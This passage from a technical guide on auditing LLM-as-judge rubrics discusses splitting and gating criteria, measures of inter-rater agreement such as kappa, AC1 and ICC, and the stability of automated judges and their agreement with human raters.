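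Results for this method are mixed. With GPT-4o as the judge, Shen and colleagues found that replacing model-chosen weights with this method raised accuracy from 72.4% to 73.3% on JudgeBench and from 72.6% to 73.7% on a larger set of human preferences. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed the weights. Accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.2% with one judge and rose from 73.0% to 73.3% with another.

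### Dividing and filtering automatically

The weighting method is the last step of a larger procedure. A model first writes criteria for a task after seeing eight sample responses. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model divides it into finer ones. The procedure then discards new criteria that overlap with existing ones or that favor a weak model's output over a stronger model's. It stops after a set number of rejections (15 in the main experiments). On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

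GPT-4o chose the better response in 55.6% of JudgeBench pairs without a rubric and in 73.3% with the full procedure, but this 17.7-point difference overstates the benefit of dividing criteria. With a rubric that a model wrote in one pass after seeing sample responses, accuracy was already 66.8%. Dividing and filtering the criteria together, with equal weights, raised it to 70.0%, a gain of 3.2 points on a test of only 350 pairs. On the larger set of human preferences, the same two steps raised accuracy by 6.5 points, from 64.7% to 71.2%.

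The quality of the sample responses made a bigger difference. The equal-weight version scored 70.0% with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 57.4% with samples from GPT-4o alone. Shen and colleagues warn that dividing criteria too finely can produce ones that track quirks of the samples, such as their style.

Their rule for dividing also suits rubrics used to compare responses. A criterion that every response meets can't help a judge choose between two of them, so it makes sense to look for finer differences. But if a shop wants to know whether replies are good enough to send, the criterion "The reply tells the customer that she can return the headphones" is useful even if every reply passes. Dividing it just because it is easy to meet would make the rubric harder to pass without making it more relevant.

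### Context that a part can lose

The meaning of a short criterion may depend on the heading or larger criterion it came from. "Gives the date", for example, could refer to the date of purchase or the last day for a return. Qian and colleagues tested whether judges benefit from seeing this context. They arranged expert-written criteria from HealthBench and RubricBench into trees, with broad qualities at the top and atomic criteria at the bottom. They then edited correct responses to violate particular criteria and asked two judges to find exactly those violations.

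Showing the judge each criterion together with the broader headings above it improved accuracy in all six settings, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. In the simplest setting, with one violation per response, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8% for one judge and from 33.9% to 37.3% for the other. The scores are low partly because a judge got no credit unless it found every violation and raised no false alarms. The gain is modest, but it only requires adding a line or two to the prompt.

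Another method used the tree to save work. The judge first decided which broad branches might contain a violation, then checked the criteria only in those branches. In all six settings, this did worse than checking every criterion separately, by up to 7.5 points. When the judge wrongly cleared a branch, it never checked the criteria under it.

Listing sub-criteria does not always help judges agree. In Han and Kim's experiments, judges agreed less when given rubrics as lists of sub-criteria.

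### Dividing answers and references

Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested a different operation. A judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference. Zhang compared four prompts, each of which used a single call:

- The judge divides the candidate answer into claims and checks each against the reference.
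- The judge divides nothing and applies a holistic rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
- The judge divides the reference into claims and checks whether the candidate covers each one.
- The judge divides both.

The judges saw the same inputs and had similarly detailed instructions. Each of the three datasets had 200 questions with two candidate answers per question, for 400 rows per dataset. One candidate was an exact copy of the reference. In TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the other candidate was a wrong answer. In ASQA, whose questions have several valid readings, and QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, the other candidate contained only half of the expected answers and was labeled "partially supported".

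The table gives accuracy in percent for Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, in that order.

| What the judge divides | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 97.5 / 97.8 / 96.3 | 77.8 / 56.5 / 55.0 | 97.5 / 92.8 / 95.3 |
| Nothing (holistic) | 97.0 / 96.8 / 93.0 | 85.0 / 72.0 / 69.8 | 99.3 / 99.8 / 99.3 |
| Reference | 98.5 / 97.3 / 95.5 | 97.5 / 93.3 / 86.8 | 99.5 / 99.5 / 99.8 |
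| Both | 98.0 / 98.0 / 96.8 | 90.0 / 80.3 / 75.5 | 98.3 / 98.8 / 99.3 |

The holistic prompt beat claim-by-claim checking of the candidate on ASQA and QAMPARI, and used fewer tokens (the units of text that determine the price of a call). A fourth judge, Sonnet 4.6, showed the same pattern on these two prompts. On ASQA, dividing the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the holistic prompt and used 28% to 29% more tokens. On QAMPARI, it used 63% to 69% more tokens and was barely more accurate, because the holistic prompt was already nearly perfect.

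One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives July 28, 1923, and adds that work on the arch began in 1928. The candidate gives only the first date. When Opus divided the candidate into claims, it found nothing false and called the answer "supported". With the holistic prompt or a divided reference, it noticed the omission and chose "partially supported". On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers contain errors instead of omissions, checking the candidate's claims worked at least as well as the holistic prompt for every judge.

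The ranking of the methods depends on whether the 1923 date alone counts as a full answer, which is debatable. Zhang labeled 60 of the rows by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all from ASQA, because those answers were correct but not exhaustive. The three judges matched the hand labels on 54, 54 and 55 rows when dividing the candidate, 52, 53 and 53 with the holistic prompt, and 50, 51 and 52 when dividing the reference. These gaps are tiny, and one person wrote the labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. But the ranking reversed when the labels changed, so a team has to decide whether omissions count before it chooses a method.

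The constructed labels also favored dividing the reference, since the prompt that does this asks almost exactly whether half of the answers are missing. When Zhang used full answers written by models instead of copies of the reference, that prompt accepted only 16% to 38% of them. Some of those answers were probably incomplete, so the true error rate is unclear.

Chen and colleagues cite this study in their survey of rubrics as evidence that fine division can hide omissions. That is a fair summary of the results when judges divided candidate answers, but Zhang divided only answers and references, not rubric criteria. If anything, a rubric with one criterion for each required fact resembles the divided reference, which was the best method for finding omissions. This is only an analogy, because no judge in the study scored answers against a divided rubric.

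### When to divide, keep whole or gate

An auditor should divide a criterion if a response could meet one part and fail another, and people who use the score would care which part failed. The parts should split the original criterion's weight, and the judge should see that criterion alongside them.

A trial on real responses can show whether any response passes one part of a criterion and fails another. Even if the parts match on all 30 responses in a trial, the true rate of mismatches could be nearly 10%, so the result is a reason to merge them only if a rare mismatch would do little harm. A part about a dangerous drug interaction might deserve its own criterion even if every response in the trial passed it.

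A criterion should stay whole when its parts are interchangeable examples, or when it is about how the parts fit together. For instance, "The return instructions are in a workable order" can't be checked one step at a time, because every step may be correct while the order is wrong.

If one part of a criterion is worthless without another, the auditor can split them into two criteria and add a gate, a rule that the dependent part earns points only if the other part passes. In the repaired headphones rubric, telling the customer that she can return the headphones is worth 4 points out of 10, and telling her how to get a return label is worth 3. Let v₁ and v₂ be the verdicts on these two criteria, with 1 for met and 0 for not met. Together the criteria contribute 4v₁ + 3v₂ points without a gate and 4v₁ + 3v₁v₂ with one. A reply that wrongly refuses the return but explains how to get a label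 would score at most 60% without the gate and 30% with it.

The judge should still score both criteria, and the software should apply the gate afterward. This avoids the unchecked branches in Qian and colleagues' experiment and leaves a record of both verdicts. However, if the judge wrongly fails the first criterion, the gate makes a good reply lose 7 points instead of 4, so the auditor should gate only on criteria that raters score consistently.

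## Measuring agreement among human raters

To find out which criteria raters score consistently, an auditor needs people to score real responses. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose responses that range from clearly bad to clearly good, with plenty in between.
2. Train at least two raters on practice responses, then have each score the audit responses without seeing the other's verdicts.
3. Record a verdict and a short reason for every criterion.
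4. Calculate agreement for each criterion before adding up any totals.
5. Go through the disagreements with the raters, but keep the original verdicts.

Agreement can depend a good deal on which responses the raters grade. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians in HealthBench mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern is circular, because Borgohain and Mariathas estimated each response's quality from the same verdicts, but a weaker pattern remained when they left each case out of its own estimate. They also cite research in which pathologists reached 75.3% agreement on breast biopsies overall but only 48% on borderline cases. An audit that uses only clearly good and clearly bad responses will therefore make the rubric look more reliable than it is.

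Raters can give the same total score and still disagree on individual criteria. With the repaired headphones rubric, one rater might give a reply 4 points for telling the customer she can return the headphones. Another might give it 3 points for explaining how to get a label and 1 for politeness. Both totals are 4 out of 10, but the raters disagree on three criteria.

### Five measures of agreement

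Percent agreement, p_o, is the share of responses on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but two raters who pass almost everything will usually agree whatever the replies say. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement that the raters' pass rates would produce by chance. If the two raters pass fractions p₁ and p₂ of the responses, then p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

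Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement you would expect if you shuffled all the verdicts and reassigned them. For two raters and yes-or-no verdicts, D_o = 1 − p_o. If the raters gave n₁ "met" and n₀ "not met" verdicts, n in total, then D_e = 2n₁n₀ / (n(n − 1)). On a scale from 1 to 5, alpha can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as larger than one between 4 and 5.

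Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced a coefficient called AC1, which estimates chance differently:

AC1 = (p_o − p_g) / (1 − p_g)

With two categories, p_g = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the raters' pass rates. With K categories, p_g is the sum of πₖ(1 − πₖ) over all categories, divided by K − 1, where πₖ is the share of verdicts in category k. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that p_g can't exceed 0.5.

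The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores such as rubric totals. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses:

ICC = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_r + σ²_e)

The three variances come from the responses (σ²_s), from some raters being stricter than others (σ²_r), and from everything else (σ²_e). If they are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the ICC for a single rater is 0.60. If only the ranking of the responses matters, the auditor can leave out σ²_r, which gives 0.67. If the final score is the average of several raters' scores, the auditor divides σ²_r and σ²_e by the number of raters, which gives 0.82 for three. That version would suit *DRBench Pro* (2026), which had three experts rate 72 research reports from 1 to 10 and used the mean of their ratings.

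| Measure | Scale | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two; with more, average over the pairs |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories; a weighted version for ordered ones | The same two for every response |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ordered scales or numbers | Two or more; some verdicts can be missing |
| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered categories; AC2 for ordered scales | Two or more |
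| ICC | Numbers | Two or more; usually all score every response |

With more than two raters, the auditor should also check agreement within each pair. In *Interrater reliability in the assessment of physiotherapy students*, the ICC for one overall rating was 0.755 for one pair of examiners and 0.011 for another.

### The prevalence problem

These measures can give very different results when almost every response passes. In this example, two raters score 100 responses on one criterion, first when most responses pass and then when half do.

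| | Most pass | Half pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 90 | 46 |
| Both say "not met" | 2 | 46 |
| Only rater A says "met" | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater B says "met" | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When most responses pass, each rater says "met" 94 times. The calculations are:

- Kappa: p_e = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so κ = (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.
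- Alpha: the raters give 188 "met" and 12 "not met" verdicts, so D_e = (2 × 188 × 12) / (200 × 199) = 0.113, and α = 1 − 0.080/0.113 = 0.29.
- AC1: p_g = 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 = (0.920 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91.

When half pass, p_e and p_g are both 0.5, so kappa and AC1 are the same.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the low kappa is still useful to the auditor. It shows that the raters agree that most responses pass but often disagree about which ones fail. When most responses pass, the raters give 12 "not met" verdicts in total, and only four of those (two from each rater) are on responses that both raters fail. When half pass, 92 of the 100 "not met" verdicts match.

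In real data, raters can agree almost every time and still have a kappa of zero. *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young* tested a form for describing recovery stories. Raters coded the stories twice, and on whether the narrator had a visual difficulty, they gave the same answer both times in 98.8% of cases on average, but the kappa was 0.00. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a similar pattern among language models.

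### Arguments for and against AC1

The best evidence for AC1 comes from *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), in which more than 300 people judged the lengths of bars online. The researchers paired the ratings and grouped the pairs into 384 sessions of 100. Because they knew the correct answers, they could estimate how often two raters had agreed by luck and subtract that from percent agreement to get the "true" reliability.

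True reliability averaged 0.555. AC1 came close, averaging 0.600, while kappa averaged only 0.240. In the most lopsided sessions, where 99% of the answers belonged in one category, true reliability was 0.560, AC1 was 0.619 and kappa was 0.044. Percent agreement was too high on average, at 0.685, but it was the best guide to which sessions were more reliable.

The same experiment shows a weakness of AC1. When the bars were almost the same length and raters often had to guess, the true reliability was 0.142, and kappa (0.022) was closer to it than AC1 (0.389).

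AC1 can also be high when raters don't read the responses. Suppose two raters each say "met" at random 90% of the time. They will agree on 82% of the responses (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa is 0, as it should be, because neither rater's verdicts depend on the responses. But AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78.

The right agreement statistic depends on what the auditor wants to know. Percent agreement directly measures how often a second rater would give the same verdict. If the rubric is meant to catch rare bad replies, a low kappa is a useful warning of problems that AC1 can hide. It is safest to report both kappa and AC1, as *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* did for marks in baby teeth, and to include the four counts used to calculate them.

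### Why fixed labels mislead

Many papers translate a coefficient into a word using a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

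In the example where most responses pass, the same verdicts show "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1 for this reason. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) chose AC1 because of the kappa paradox but still interpreted it with those labels. This probably did little harm, since its judges gave the same verdict on more than 99% of repeat runs.

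Other fields use different words for the same numbers. The physiotherapy study calls an ICC of 0.559 "fair" and one of 0.755 "excellent", but on Landis and Koch's scale those values would be "moderate" and "substantial".

A better threshold is based on the decision the scores will support. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, added simulated errors to 300 time measurements to learn how much error corresponds to a given level of agreement. A shop that sends only replies scoring at least 70% could more simply count how often replacing one rater with the other would change whether a reply is sent.

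### What to report

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers on language-model judges and found that they rarely explained how they had handled ties, invalid outputs or "cannot assess" verdicts. The paper also warns against presenting several statistics as if each were separate evidence. For yes-or-no verdicts, five popular ones are always equal: Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ_b, the Matthews correlation coefficient and phi. If a and d count the responses that both raters pass and both fail, and b and c count the two kinds of disagreement, then

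φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The five statistics are equal because there are only two possible verdicts. Spearman's ρ, for example, is Pearson's r calculated on ranks, and ranking a list of zeros and ones only replaces them with two other numbers, which doesn't change r. On a scale from 1 to 5, the statistics can differ.

Kappa has the same numerator as phi, apart from a factor of 2, but a different denominator. The two are equal if the raters have the same pass rate or if kappa and phi are both 0. Otherwise, kappa is closer to zero. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, the pass rates are 50% and 60%, kappa is 0.400, and phi is 0.408. In the table above, the raters' pass rates match in the case where most responses pass, so phi is also 0.29. Replacing kappa with a correlation would therefore not avoid the paradox.

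None of these numbers shows which rater is stricter, because they stay the same when the raters are swapped, so Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the four counts. If every verdict on a criterion is the same, phi is undefined and kappa is uninformative, so they advise reporting the counts and marking the coefficient as not available.

Papers should also say what they did with "cannot assess" verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items in which each rater uses that verdict 20 times. There are three common ways to handle it:

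| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items used | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out any item where either rater used it | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third verdict | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

Leaving items out gives the best figures here, but they describe only the 70 items on which both raters were willing to commit themselves.

Pooling criteria can be even more misleading. Suppose two raters answer at random, saying "met" 90% of the time on one criterion and 10% of the time on another. Kappa is 0 for each criterion. If the auditor pools equal numbers of verdicts on both, the raters still agree 82% of the time, but the overall pass rate is 50%, so the agreement expected by chance is also 50% and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. This value reflects only that both raters usually mark the first criterion as met and the second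 as not met. An auditor who reports a pooled kappa should therefore also report kappa for each criterion.

### Agreement on two expert benchmarks

Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's own evaluation found 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. The 22.5% disagreement rate mentioned earlier comes from their analysis of 29,511 cases, each consisting of one response judged on one consensus criterion. The median case had two physicians, and 77.0% of all verdicts were "met".

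Those figures allow a rough estimate of agreement beyond chance. If exactly two physicians rated every case, kappa would be about 0.36 and AC1 about 0.65. Even the kappa may be too high, because it pools criteria with different pass rates.

Agreement was much higher in *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long professional reports with 7,347 verdicts on answers to 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The expert who wrote each task also wrote its rubric and gave yes-or-no verdicts on three answers. Two other experts in the same field then re-scored 1,127 answer-criterion pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among a group of raters, was 0.912. With this many verdicts, kappa is almost identical to Krippendorff's alpha.

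The criteria probably explain some of the difference. Many of ProfBench's criteria require a report to make a specific point, such as that breaking a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. HealthBench's consensus criteria are more general. ProfBench's experts also had to pass a test before joining, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

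### What a disagreement can mean

A low agreement figure indicates a problem but doesn't identify its cause. To find it, the auditor can reread each disputed response with the raters and compare their reasons. There are four common explanations.

Raters may disagree because a criterion is vague. If they disagree about "The reply is helpful", and one looked for return instructions while another looked for a friendly tone, the auditor should rewrite the criterion.

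A rater who disagrees with everyone else on many criteria, or whose pass rate is far from the others', may need more training. The auditor can retrain that rater and have them score new responses. Retraining won't always help. In HealthBench, differences in the physicians' overall strictness explained very little of the variation in verdicts.

A rater may have made a slip, such as missing the sentence that explains how to get a label. The rater will usually change the verdict at once when shown the sentence. The auditor should still calculate agreement from the original verdicts, because raters will also make slips when they use the rubric in practice.

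Finally, raters may disagree because both verdicts are defensible. For example, two raters may be judging whether a reply that begins "As our returns page explains, you have 30 days" lectures the customer. They may agree on what the criterion means and what the reply says, but disagree on whether this wording is enough to count as lecturing. More training might make their verdicts match, but only by teaching them to give one of two reasonable answers.

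### When more than one verdict is reasonable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this last situation rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks use forced choice, where each rater must pick one verdict. The alternative is to ask each rater for a response set, which is every verdict they consider reasonable.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains that forced-choice ratings don't show why people's answers vary. Raters may interpret the task differently, make mistakes, or find two verdicts acceptable but have to pick one.

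Suppose ten raters decide whether the "returns page" reply is polite. Four think it clearly lectures the customer, so they accept only "not met". The other six think either verdict is reasonable, and choose "met" when they have to pick one.

| Question to raters | "Met" | "Not met" |
|---|---|---|
| Which verdict do you choose? | 6 | 4 |
| Which verdicts are reasonable? | 6 | 10 |

The majority label is "met", but four of the ten raters reject that verdict, while all ten accept "not met". A judge that answers "not met" would lose a point for giving the only verdict every rater accepts. The same 6–4 vote could also come from six raters who firmly believe the reply is polite. The majority label is "met" in both cases, as it would be if all ten raters had voted "met".

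This can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Across 11 rating tasks and nine language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation with forced-choice ratings sometimes selected a worse judge than validation with response sets did. In the worst case, that judge performed 31% worse.

With only two raters, every disagreement is a tie, so it yields no majority label. Han and Kim excluded ties when they compared judges with physicians on HealthBench, which left about 650 of their 799 cases. We can therefore learn little from their result about the cases that physicians found hardest to agree on.

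The auditor should keep every rater's verdict, even if the final report also needs a single label. The auditor can then compare a judge with each rater separately, as in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026). For criteria that raters keep disagreeing on, the auditor can ask for response sets or add a third option, "either verdict is reasonable". The third option may lower percent agreement, and some raters may use it to avoid hard decisions, so the auditor should check how often each rater chooses it.

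## Measuring agreement among automated judges

Once human raters have shown how far people agree on a criterion, the auditor can make three comparisons with automated judges:

- A judge with itself: the judge scores the same responses several times with the same prompt. The rate at which its verdicts flip is its run-to-run noise.
- Judges with one another: their disagreements point to criteria that are vague, or to a judge that is too weak to apply them.
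- A judge with human raters: only this comparison can show whether the judge applies the rubric as people do.

Automated judges can give the same verdict on every run and agree with one another, yet still disagree with people. Suppose every judge on a panel passes a reply as polite if it contains the words "thank you". All of them would pass "Thank you for managing to include your order number this time" on every run, although most people would say it mocks the customer.

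### Why judges from one developer are not independent witnesses

Agreement among judges is more convincing when they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may well share mistakes too.

Automated judges that make the same errors can agree more often than judges that err independently, yet have a less accurate majority vote. Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 10% of responses. If their errors are independent, any two judges agree on 82% of responses (0.9² + 0.1²), and the majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. If they all make the same errors, they agree on every response, but the majority vote is wrong on 10%.

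Han and Kim ran a panel of five judges in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, the three Claude models averaged a weighted kappa of 0.707 with one another. Three small models from different developers (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite) averaged 0.578. On HealthBench the two averages were closer, at 0.410 and 0.378. The two groups also differ in model size, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from sharing a developer.

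The formula for correlated criteria also applies to judges. If the errors of five judges correlate at 0.5, the panel is equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges.

### Stable verdicts, unstable reasons

Shergadwala tested how consistently judges repeat their own verdicts on two human-resources tasks, writing a performance review and writing a career vision statement. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model) wrote 320 texts for 80 invented employees. The same four models then judged every text 90 times at temperature 0, the least random setting. For each yes-or-no criterion, the judge wrote a justification and then a verdict.

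Average agreement between verdicts from different runs ranged from 99.3% to 99.99%, depending on the task and on whether the criteria were objective or subjective. The small model's agreement fell to 88.6% on a compound criterion about the name and review period in the first sentence.

The reasons changed much more. A program extracted the number, quotation or claim each justification relied on, and grouped those with nearly the same meaning. The stability of the reasons is the share of runs in the largest group.

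| Criterion | Stability of reasons |
|---|---|
| The review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| The vision statement is action-oriented | 35% |
| The review avoids absolute terms | 47% |
| The headline is a punchy slogan | 83% |
| The review has at least two project examples | 96% |
| The review includes a required phrase about growth | 99% |

The word counts are the clearest problem. A judge might count 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, and pass the text both times. If the true length were close to 200, the same miscounting could change the verdict. A program can count words exactly, so Shergadwala recommends using code for any criterion that code can check.

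Changes in a judge's reasons between runs are less worrying when the criterion is subjective. A judge might cite "transform" as evidence of action-oriented writing on one run and "lead" on another, and both could be good evidence. The program also grouped justifications strictly, so it may have counted two phrasings of the same reason as different reasons.

Shergadwala did not compare the verdicts with correct answers, so the 99% figures say nothing about accuracy. They also come from older models. Han and Kim ran their newer panel three times on a sample of items and counted how often two runs gave different scores:

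| Judge | SummEval (1 to 5) | HealthBench (met or not met) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.6% | 8.6% |

Newer and larger judges were not necessarily more stable. Haiku, the oldest Claude model on the panel, was the most stable, probably because it ran at temperature 0. Scores changed more often on SummEval, partly because its five-point scale leaves more room for small changes.

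Noise figures also depend on how researchers count disagreements between runs. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of giving the less common verdict. Two runs will then differ 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), but at least one of five runs will differ from the majority about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Han and Kim used the first method and Roy and colleagues used the second, so their figures are not directly comparable.

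### Accuracy on single criteria

*RubricEval*, a benchmark from March 2026, tests whether judges give the right verdict on individual criteria. Each of its 3,486 items has an instruction, a model's response and one criterion that a person wrote or checked.

Language models produced the labels in three stages. Four judges first scored each response on all its criteria at once, and the researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then scored the remaining criteria individually and gave reasons. The 2,034 items on which they now agreed became the Easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 items on which those two agreed became the Hard set, and the researchers discarded the others.

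Two people labeled 160 random items and matched the benchmark's labels 85.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. In an earlier trial on 506 human-labeled items, the four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they were unanimous. On disputed items, their majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for o3 alone. The researchers therefore did not simply take a vote, since adding weaker judges to a good one can lower accuracy.

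The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that are met and its accuracy on criteria that are not. A judge that answers "met" to everything scores 50%.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 63.1% |
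| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |

The winner, o3, had an advantage because it helped label the Hard set. That set contains only criteria on which other judges had disagreed twice, so the 37% error rate of GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard judge, doesn't apply to ordinary verdicts.

The researchers also compared the accuracy of four judges across types of criteria. Three of the four scored below their own average on criteria about staying on topic, general quality and keeping to an assigned role. Other weaknesses were specific to one model. GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of criteria about the order of items, while the other three scored between 80.0% and 94.7%. An auditor can't assume that a criterion easy for one judge will be easy for another.

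Judging one criterion at a time helped here too. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% that way and 70.4% when it judged the whole list at once, giving reasons both times. This comparison is somewhat unfair to whole-list judging, since the benchmark includes only items on which judges had disagreed when they scored the whole list. In another test that avoided this problem, three judges scored one model's responses to a different benchmark. Their scores ranged from 55% to 80% when they judged whole lists without giving reasons, but only from 62% to 74% when they judged each criterion separately and gave reasons.

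The models in *RubricEval* date from 2025 or earlier. Han and Kim's panel is newer, but it still often disagreed with physicians on HealthBench. Its majority verdicts had an average F1 of 0.68 across "met" and "not met" when compared with the physicians' majority verdicts. Alpha among the five judges was 0.375, close to the rough kappa of 0.36 for physicians in the previous section. The judges ran on low reasoning settings and might do better on higher ones.

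### Agreeing with one another but not with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 judges, 27 of them adapted versions of other models, on two benchmarks in Indian languages. In one benchmark, three people rated each of 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life. Five judges rated the same answers: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters. The correlation between people gives a standard for judging the other figures.

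| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

The judges agreed with one another about as well as people did on the first two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective. But their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the human level on those criteria, compared with 88% on task quality, which has requirements a rater can check. An auditor who saw only the judges' agreement with one another would have missed this difference.

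The result also depends on whether judges and human raters are compared with the same reference. An average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier to match. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges with the average of all three people, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519. The correlation between two people was only 0.474, so the judges would have seemed better than a human rater. A fairer method is to set one person aside, then compare both that person and the judge with the average of the other two.

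Mukherjee and colleagues used this method to test whether a larger panel would help. They converted each correlation r into an angle, θ = arccos |r|, which is 0° for perfectly correlated scores and 90° for uncorrelated scores.

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges averaged | Estimated limit | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |
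| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |

Averaging helped on every criterion, but on the two subjective ones even an unlimited panel of such judges would fall slightly short of one person. For hallucinations, the estimated gap is less than one degree, which is too small to support a firm conclusion. The comparison is also between a whole panel and one person, and averaging several people would improve the human figure too.

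Choosing judges from different developers may not solve the problem. On the second benchmark, which covers community health, the two judges in each of the three pairs with the most similar scores came from different developers. When picking the better of two answers, judges also agreed far more with one another (kappa 0.445) than with people (0.128). But the benchmark merged its annotators' labels into one set, so there is no figure for agreement between people, and noisy human labels could explain part of the gap.

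The size of the effect also varied by language. In the first benchmark, judges' correlation with each other exceeded their correlation with people by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu. Task quality was the only checkable criterion, so the contrast between checkable and subjective criteria needs testing with more checkable ones.

### What judges may be agreeing about

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that judges often agree because they reward the same surface features. In one example, a model wrote an investment pitch for a for-profit school tutoring company in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, but neither accounted for a 2021 policy that banned such companies. The researchers then had the judges write down relevant knowledge and their own likely biases before scoring. Claude lowered its score to 6.5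 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

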